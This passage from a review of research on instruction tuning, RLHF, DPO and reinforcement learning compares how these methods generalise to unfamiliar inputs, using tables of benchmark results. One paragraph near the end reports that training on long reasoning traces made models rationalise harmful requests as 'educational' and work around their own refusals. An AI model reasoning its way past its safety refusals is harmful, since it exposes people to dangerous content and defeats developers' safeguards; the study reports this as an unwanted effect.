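A model that understands an instruction should still follow it when it is worded differently. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun and Shaib (2023) recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who helped write 319 new instructions for over 80 tasks. Sun and Shaib compared these with wordings from each model's tuning data. All five models scored lower on average with the new instructions. The drop ranged from 2.2 points for an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 (a T5 model tuned on an enlarged FLAN collection) to 5.6 for the smaller Alpaca.

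The averages combine tasks with very different results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Flan-T5 lost only about half a point. On tasks with several possible categories, the smaller Alpaca model's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The gap did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

Sun and Shaib also gave the largest Flan-T5 familiar instructions for the *wrong* task whose answer format still fitted. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with these than with new instructions for the right task. In line with Kung and Peng's results, part of what the model had learned from tuning was to recognise certain strings of words and answer in the format that went with them.

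As a remedy, Sun and Shaib put a few trainable vectors, a *soft prompt*, in front of the input and left the model's own weights alone. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the tuning data and trained the vectors to minimise

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer. L_KL is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with a paraphrase and with the original instruction. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language tasks, the method raised Alpaca's score with new instructions from 42.9 to 46.6. The gap between its scores with familiar and new wordings narrowed from 4.7 points to 1.3, and the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 narrowed from 4.2 to 2.2. Fine-tuning all of Flan-T5's weights on the same paraphrases cut its score with new instructions from 51.9 to 42.3, so adding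 paraphrases to the training data was not enough by itself.

### The same questions asked of newer models

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from how answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with twelve prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when scored by a common automatic method that compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer option. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model judged whether the written answers were right.

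Average scores can stay steady even when results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers and gave the same verdict across all twelve templates on 73% of questions. On the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others.

Larger and more recent models mostly keep their scores when a prompt is reworded without errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest loss from paraphrasing was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5 for Qwen3 32B, 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 5.7 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. The largest loss from typos, odd spacing and similar damage was between 6 and 10 points for every model. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier and easier. It also reworded the questions, whereas Sun and Shaib's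 volunteers reworded the instructions, so the two studies don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, the results suggest that the sensitivity to rewording found in older models has become small in most of these.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten related versions of each of 541 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum word count. A model passes only if it gets all ten right. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, from its ordinary accuracy of 95.9% to about 78%, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell by 61.8%. GPT-5's drop is no evidence of unusual sensitivity to phrasing, since a model that passed each version independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time, and some versions change the requirement itself.

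Kung and Peng's question, whether models use the content of an instruction, now has a different answer for large models than for small ones. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks with the goal reversed, for example by asking for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question or the opposite of a film review's sentiment. They counted how often a model still gave the usual correct answer, among the items it got right under normal instructions:

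| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Science questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 36% | 37% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The smallest models kept doing the familiar task. The 9-billion-parameter model was close to chance, and its figure for film reviews varied enormously between three wordings of the same request. Only the largest model was far below chance on all three datasets, which required using the content of the instruction. Even that model sometimes reverted to the familiar task. When told to double the answer to arithmetic problems, it gave the undoubled answer 18% of the time on one dataset, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. These finished models had been through more than instruction tuning, so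 the improvement with size can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

Instruction-tuned models also still struggle with answer format. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removed the text of the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so models could only guess. Tuned models often scored below chance, which suggests they failed even to give a valid label.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, came closest to repeating FLAN. They tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, using 37 of FLAN's tasks in the main experiments. Llama 2 13B did best on the tasks it had trained on, less well on related tasks and worst on unrelated ones. A stricter experiment that varied how close the training tasks were to the test task showed the same trend, but with only two test tasks it was not statistically significant. The tuned models'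 scores also tracked those of their base models when the base models had worked examples in the prompt, and tuning did not enable the models to solve any task that the base models could not solve with such examples. The finding that instruction tuning transfers to unseen tasks therefore still holds, but the transfer weakens as those tasks become less similar to the training tasks.

Varied training tasks can also help in reinforcement learning. *Vero* (2026) reports that training models that process both images and text on a single category of task often lowered their performance in other categories. For one model, training on any category other than captioning and instruction following lowered its captioning and instruction-following score by 16 to 36 points. Training on a mixture of all the categories, with the same total number of examples, prevented these losses.

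### What a held-out test can show

FLAN keeps the base model the same and excludes the tested type of task from tuning, so any difference in test results comes from training on other tasks. The experiment does not show what the model carried over from them. Many task clusters share a format, such as choosing one of several options, and a model can learn the format in one cluster and benefit from it in another.

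Comparing a model's score with random guessing reveals part of this problem, and restricting the model to permitted labels removes more of it. When Kung and Peng applied that restriction, the classification accuracy of T0, another instruction-tuned T5 model, rose from 34% to 51%, while Tk-Instruct's rose only from 44% to 47%. T0 was therefore better than Tk-Instruct at unseen classification tasks, and had scored lower without the restriction mainly because its answers were in the wrong format.

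How "unseen" a task is also depends on how researchers group tasks. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective. Removing whole clusters, or every dataset with a shared source, from training makes leakage less likely, but a model can still learn most of what a reading-comprehension test requires from a question-answering task.

Overlap with pretraining is harder to remove. Wei and colleagues looked for test examples in LaMDA-PT's pretraining text and found no evidence that overlap had substantially affected the results. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not run such a check, since nobody outside the companies that trained Llama 2 and Mistral knows exactly what text they used. Even if a search finds no copied examples, the base model's pretraining text still contains many translations, quizzes and reviews with star ratings.

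Test questions in the pretraining data can bias the comparison even though both copies of the model were trained on the same text. Suppose the base model has memorised the answer to a test question but, when given the question, continues with another question. Instruction tuning trains it to answer, so it now gives the memorised answer. Its score on an "unseen" task rises, although it has only become better at reproducing an answer from its training data. One way to look for this effect is to reword the test questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports lower accuracy on paraphrased benchmark questions and raises memorisation as a possible cause, though poor paraphrases could also lower the scores.

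Outsiders can no longer run FLAN's test on most commercial models, because they can't tell which tasks a model wasn't trained on without its instruction-tuning data. Sun and Shaib left out Meta's Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not released that data. Reversed goals and altered wordings are partial substitutes, since a developer is less likely to have trained on them. Most of the controlled evidence that tuning on some tasks helps with others still comes from models that researchers tuned themselves, which are much smaller or older than the models people now use.

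## Experiments comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on shifted inputs

The experiments with FLAN and its successors trained models only on example answers, so they can't show what human feedback adds. To measure that, researchers have to train one copy of a base model with SFT alone and another with SFT followed by RLHF, then test both on inputs unlike the training data. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison, whereas almost all earlier work on RLHF had tested models on the same kind of input they were trained on.

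### Reddit to news, simple instructions to complex ones

All the main models started from LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts and the summaries that came with them. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons by hired annotators, then used it both to train the SFT model further with RLHF and to pick the best of 16 summaries sampled from the SFT model. To save computation, they updated only the last fifth of the network's layers.

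The instruction-following experiments used existing models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, also based on LLaMA 7B. One test set contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training data. A second, AlpacaEval, contained instructions from several public datasets. The third contained requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer.

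RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on all five test sets, both familiar and unfamiliar. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries and worse on instructions. The generalisation gap, which is the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, was much weaker evidence for RLHF. All three methods lost about the same amount when the inputs changed from Reddit to news, and also when they changed from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. RLHF lost clearly less than SFT only on the multi-step instructions, the hardest shift.

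When GPT-4 compared RLHF and SFT answers directly, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggested that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs become less familiar, which would help explain why it works so well in chatbots, but one hard shift is weak evidence for that trend.

The reward model lost little accuracy in the move from Reddit to news. Its preferences matched annotators' in 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. Annotators also agree with one another less often about news, roughly 66% of the time compared with 70% for Reddit, so less consistent labels may explain most of the drop. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model generated worse summaries to choose from, while the reward model selected among them about as well as before.

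They also trained OPT models, an older Meta family, with between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For these, they split the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest size, best-of-N again did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, and RLHF's generalisation gap shrank as the models grew. But they scored the outputs with another reward model trained on the same collection of human preferences, which favours any method that optimises for those preferences.

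### The choice of judge

GPT-4 stood in for human judges in the main experiments, and a small check with people gave a different result for news. GPT-4 and two human raters compared 25 summaries from each model on each dataset with the reference summaries:

| Preferred to the reference summary | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, news | RLHF, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
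| Human raters | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

In GPT-4's ratings, SFT lost 32 points between Reddit and news and RLHF lost 16. In the human ratings, SFT lost 10 and RLHF lost 18. RLHF therefore generalised better according to GPT-4's ratings and SFT according to the human ones, but the samples are too small to tell which is right, since the 16-point difference on news in GPT-4's ratings comes from four summaries.

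Kirk and colleagues had better evidence that GPT-4 is a reasonable judge in general. On a larger set of existing comparisons, it agreed with the annotators about as often as annotators agree with one another. But a judge with that level of agreement could still favour the style of one particular model.

The most obvious risk is length bias, because RLHF models tend to write longer answers and language models used as judges often rate longer answers higher. The summarisation prompt told GPT-4 to favour concision, but the instruction tests used AlpacaEval's standard prompt, and the win rates were not corrected for length. Longer answers are also more likely to cover every step of a multi-step request. RLHF's best result may therefore reflect both a real improvement and the judge's bias towards longer answers.

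### Separating the method from the data

The RLHF summariser also had more information to learn from. The SFT summariser imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The RLHF version started from that model and then learned from the judgments of annotators who followed a list of quality criteria. Any kind of training on those judgments might have improved its summaries.

Best-of-16 partly separates the two explanations because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. For summaries, it beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news, so the annotators' judgments were enough to produce the improvement. For instructions, RLHF did better, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why.

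*Metis-SPECS* (2025) describes a more even comparison, between SFT and DPO, on reasoning tasks with a set answer format. SFT trained the model to imitate the same answers that DPO used as preferred examples, and both methods had the same data budget. DPO learned the training format more slowly but did better when the test required a different one. A combination of the two losses generalised best. DPO also used rejected answers, so the result fits Goldberg's argument that negative feedback carries extra information. But it gives no evidence about on-policy training, because DPO learned from a fixed set of answers.

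### Newer base models and more training methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They compared SFT with five preference-training methods. The two on-policy methods are PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm and the one Kirk and colleagues used, and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The three that learn from fixed data are DPO; KTO, which uses answers individually marked good or bad; and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one loss.

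GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human reference. In the results below, both the SFT stage and the preference stage used only Reddit data:

| Win rate against the reference | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 16% | 42% | 39% |
| SFT only | 60% | 36% | 43% | 39% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44% | 60% | 48% | 42% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63% | 59% | 51% | 43% |
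| SFT, then DPO | 85% | 38% | 41% | 40% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81% | 51% | 41% | 40% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61% | 35% | 67% | 54% |

Both on-policy methods beat SFT on news by about 23 points with Llama, but by only 3 or 4 with OLMo. Llama's PPO result is also strange, because training on Reddit preferences made its Reddit summaries worse than the SFT model's but its news summaries much better. The PPO model's generalisation gap of −15 points looks excellent partly because its score on familiar inputs is so low. Karouzos and colleagues give one score per configuration without error bars, so it is hard to say which of these differences would recur in another training run.

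The second shift was from engineering questions on Reddit to cooking questions. With Llama, the choice of method made little difference. Every version trained on the engineering data won between 58% and 62% of the cooking comparisons, and the untrained base model won 61%. With OLMo, SFT won 64%, while PPO and GRPO each won 58%. RLHF's lead in absolute terms therefore does not hold for every base model and task.

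The win rates may also miss some changes in the models' answers. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a Llama model trained with DPO on engineering answers wrote about smoke, flare-ups and fire risk. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge often rated such answers as helpful even though they were out of place on a cooking forum. In a check with 60 pairs of answers per forum, individual annotators agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time. On average, annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time for engineering and 77% for cooking.

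In the third test, the researchers trained models on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. An OpenAI moderation tool passed 48% of answers from the OLMo base model, 47% after GRPO and 62% after KTO. The tool checks only whether an answer is unsafe, so an irrelevant answer can pass.

Adding data from the new domain often mattered more than the choice of training method. When the SFT data included news articles with their ordinary summaries, Llama's news score rose from 36% to 57% with SFT alone, and from 38% to 69% with SFT followed by DPO, even though the preference data still came only from Reddit. PPO scored 58% and GRPO 61%, so most of RLHF's large advantage over SFT disappeared for Llama. For OLMo, however, the mixed data increased GRPO's lead over SFT on news from 4 points to 15.

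*Pseudo-labelling* produced the highest news scores. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write new summaries of the news articles, and treated each as better than the original without asking annotators. After plain SFT on the new summaries, Llama 3.1 8B won 83% of the news comparisons. None of the five preference methods did better with the same data, and a tenth of the data worked just as well. In the safety test, pseudo-labelling raised OLMo's score after GRPO from 47% to 96%.

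These gains do not come from human feedback, because the preference data used a larger model's answers and an assumed ranking. The news result also depends heavily on the judge, GPT-5-nano, which preferred the larger model's summary to the original in 96.5% of a sample of the pseudo-labelled pairs. A small model that copied the larger one's style would therefore do well when judged against the same human references.

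### The reward hidden inside DPO

In the Llama results, DPO's score dropped the most of any method, from 85% on Reddit to 38% on news. The SFT stage on Reddit was partly responsible, since leaving it out raised DPO's news score to 58%. But other experiments suggest that what DPO learns about good and bad answers carries over less well than what a separate reward model learns.

DPO relies on the link between reward and probability at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. In the pairwise preference loss, it replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities:

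r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

This quantity is DPO's *implicit reward*. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Their implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × 2 × log 10, or 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that an annotator would choose the preferred answer. Minimising the loss pushes the two probabilities further apart. The trained model can also be used to compare two new answers, by measuring how much training raised or lowered the probability of each.

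Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this judge with an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. They used three language models and three training datasets, and tested each judge on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on comparisons from five others. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the preferred answer after training on HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot answers:

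| Base model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

Across all the training datasets, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one in 52% of the in-distribution tests and over 90% of the out-of-distribution tests. Under shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by up to 7 points. It also did worse in two narrower tests, one that moved from Reddit posts to news and one that kept the prompts but used answers from a different model.

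Gemma 2B was one of the exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbots, its implicit reward averaged 60% on a varied benchmark for reward models, compared with 56% for its explicit reward. Lin and colleagues suspect this happened because part of the benchmark resembles the Arena conversations.

They then tested whether the better judge also produces a better model. They started from a Gemma 2B model trained with DPO. In each round, they sampled new answers, used one of the two judges to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. The prompts differed from those the judges were trained on, so a judge that generalised better could help. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

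*Ultra-DPO* (2026) illustrates that a model can get better at judging answers without getting better at writing them. As DPO training moved a model further from its starting point, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, but the win rate of its answers peaked and then fell. In a GRPO run with a learned reward model, reward and win rate rose together. DPO did better, though, when both models had moved only a short distance, so a developer who stops early may lose nothing by using DPO.

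One likely reason for the difference is that DPO learns only from the answers in its fixed dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DPO's loss drops a constraint used in its derivation, so it allows solutions that RLHF would exclude. When the comparisons cover few kinds of answer, the loss has little control over how the model handles other kinds. In RLHF, the reward model scores new answers as the language model produces them, which helps as long as those scores are reliable for unfamiliar answers.

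### The loss of variety

RLHF produced better answers than SFT, but they were less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. For the same input, the RLHF summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, but the contradiction scores for the LLaMA models did not differ meaningfully. With the largest OPT model, the score for variety of meaning was 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after SFT, where zero means the summaries are practically identical in meaning.

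*Mode collapse* can also mean that a model writes similar text whatever the input. Kirk and colleagues compared summaries of different posts and found some evidence of this, but the effect was small. With the largest OPT model, SFT and RLHF had the same average diversity across inputs. Best-of-16 outputs were about as diverse in wording and meaning across inputs as SFT outputs, so using a reward model does not by itself explain RLHF's loss of diversity.

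Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1. Higher values generally lowered the win rate and also reduced the variety of answers to a single input, even though a stronger penalty is meant to keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The formula for the ideal distribution predicts more variety, so these runs probably did not reach that distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes, but that does not explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety.

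Loss of variety also occurs without RLHF. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama by SFT on the larger model's summaries, its score for variety of meaning was 0.07, compared with 0.46 after SFT on Reddit summaries. A pseudo-labelled DPO model described food trends, Greek island tourism and the rules of football in the same sequence of stock phrases. Less variety may be acceptable for news summaries, since readers rarely need 16 different versions. Variety matters more for fiction, or when a developer samples many answers in the hope that one is right.

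How much variety is lost also depends on the algorithm and the earlier training. After SFT on Reddit alone, PPO lowered Llama's score for variety of meaning from 0.46 to 0.21, and GRPO lowered it to 0.35. After SFT on Reddit and news together, GRPO raised the news win rate from 57% to 61%, and the variety score barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30. DPO raised the win rate from the same starting point to 69% but lowered the variety score to 0.21. Kirk and colleagues had suspected that some trade-off between quality and variety is unavoidable, but that the methods of the time reduced variety more than necessary.

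## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning on checkable answers with imitation

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation comes from an experiment that used RLVR, not RLHF. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game and a navigation task, with a program judging every attempt. Any advantage they found is evidence about reinforcement learning with a reliable checker and cannot show that learning from human preferences has the same effect, although other researchers often repeat the title as a general rule.

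### Changing the rules after training

In the card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. The prompt includes the rule for counting face cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

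Chu and colleagues first gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some supervised fine-tuning. From that checkpoint they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation:

| Test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new face values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, new face values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
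| Navigation, new direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. But with new face values, reinforcement learning added only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. In the tests with new rules, most of the difference between the methods comes from SFT lowering scores.

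Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model in the card game, the model's output rambled, the checker could not find an answer to reward, and no run improved. It failed too when started from a checkpoint with far too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule. The checker gave the model feedback on its errors and let it try again, and more rounds of this helped. The gain on the new card values was 6 points with ten rounds and half a point with one.

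### From mathematics to other subjects

A card game with altered rules is still the same game. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to different kinds of task. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong final answers. The other copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows some of their tests:

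| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
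| HaluEval (recognising made-up content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved science and planning by similar amounts, so imitating mathematics solutions transferred to some other reasoning tasks. SFT did much worse than reinforcement learning on programming and on tasks that need little reasoning. Some of its low scores may come from badly formatted answers. The SFT model scored 2.3% at detecting made-up content in a text, far below what guessing would achieve, so it probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

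Huan and colleagues asked the models for a short resignation email. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had changed the base model's ranking of 158 of the tokens in the response, many of them words of deliberation such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14. The SFT model had apparently learned to deliberate over every request as if it were a hard mathematics problem.

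Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released models. For each, they divided the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics, so a positive number means the improvement carried over. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models had negative numbers on tasks that need little reasoning, while four of the five reinforcement-learning models had positive ones. The models' different starting points weaken this evidence. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models and so had conversational skills to lose, while all five reinforcement-learning models started from base models that had yet to learn those skills. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because both copies had the same starting point.

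### Imitating worked solutions for longer

Huan and colleagues ran SFT for one and a half passes through the data, to match the length of their reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that this is too short for a model to learn from long reasoning. They collected 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, again keeping only solutions with correct answers. Each solution contained long exploratory reasoning followed by a tidy summary. Much as in the earlier study, after one pass through this data Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics and only a little at programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions.

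Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. On several tasks outside mathematics, the score fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Early in training, the model's answers grew very long and kept exploring unproductive ideas, which coincided with the lowest scores. Later it checked its work more and wrote shorter answers.

The extra passes might have helped only because they gave the model more updates. To test this, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640, with 32 examples in each, and trained one model on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once. The model trained on repeated examples scored higher, with 59.9% against 46.8% on graduate science and 51.7% against 45.4% on programming. Eight passes through all the data produced still better results. Training can also go on too long, as scores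 fell broadly, including in mathematics, after sixteen passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

The quality and form of the solutions mattered as much as the schedule. The table gives Qwen3-14B's final scores after training on four datasets of about the same size:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
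| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Full reasoning and summary | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Summary only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Full reasoning about a number game | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions were for the same problems but often skipped steps. Training on them nearly halved the programming score and did not even improve the mathematics score. A researcher who used only that dataset could easily conclude that SFT does not generalise.

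In the number game, the most informative case, the model combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. This teaches almost no mathematical knowledge and no biology or programming, but the solutions contain many examples of trying an approach, noticing a dead end and going back. Ren and colleagues conclude that such procedures can transfer to tasks with different subject matter. But the result depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at reasoning, barely improved at mathematics after the same training.

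Weaker models gained less from the mathematics solutions too. Qwen3-8B's programming score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only marginally or got worse on every test, and it kept writing long answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length and phrasing of the reasoning without learning its procedures.

Training on the full reasoning also made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the summaries alone, which had the same problems and final solutions, increased compliance much less. The base models often refused in a sentence. After training on the full reasoning, a model might begin with a warning, reason that the request could serve "educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details. Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of responses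 after training on the full reasoning, 31% after training on summaries, and 6% before training. The researchers suspect that the models had learned persistence and treated their own refusal as an obstacle to work around, which would be a form of generalisation that developers don't want.

Ren and colleagues compared their SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not conclude that imitation is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. The SFT model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, whereas the GRPO model had to find its own.

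### Varying the prompts

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why SFT collapsed on Chu and colleagues' card game. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on that game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the basic version of Sokoban, the model answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". For one test, they renamed these moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 and explained the new names in the prompt. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen scored 98% on familiar puzzles but 0% with the new names.

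Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had stopped using the instructions, since the instructions had never changed during training. They tested this with a fake environment that told the model to answer with numbers but accepted only the old words. Qwen's success rate in Sokoban returned to 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the explanation of the new names. Llama behaved the same way in both games, but Qwen scored only 1% in the fake version of the card game, so ignored instructions do not explain its failures there.

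The remedy was to vary the instructions. In each Sokoban training example, four random words stood for the four moves, and the prompt explained which was which. This fixed the renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles, so Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the examples. The results for Qwen were:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new face values | Five cards instead of four |
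|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

With the right examples, SFT did at least as well as reinforcement learning on every test except the five-card game with Llama, where SFT scored 23% and reinforcement learning scored 37%. But reinforcement learning was a weak baseline on Sokoban with Llama, where it solved only 43% of the *familiar* puzzles.

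The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on a general method once some model has one, but not that a developer could skip reinforcement learning altogether.

Reinforcement learning did outperform imitation in a test of *compositional generalisation*, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A model that has learned "jump twice" and "turn left" separately should be able to translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on four such benchmarks, starting GRPO from a model that had already been through a round of SFT. With a reward of 1 for an exactly correct output and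 0 for anything else, GRPO scored higher in every comparison, mostly by modest amounts. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 81.1% to 83.9% on a benchmark about sentence meaning, and from 11.9% to 18.5% on commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

Fu and Liu also found that, on the two benchmarks they checked, wrong answers from SFT contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data, which suggests the model was relying on familiar fragments. GRPO reduced this reliance. However, with ten attempts per question, both methods solved about the same share of questions, so GRPO had mostly made correct answers more likely.

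### Staying close to the starting model

One explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning is that it changes the model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They tried dozens of training settings for each method so that one bad setting could not decide the result. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO model had kept more of its old abilities. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

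Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training alone has this effect. The model learns from its own answers, so it tends to settle on a correct solution that was already fairly likely. SFT pulls it towards the solution in the examples, even if the model was very unlikely to produce that solution itself.

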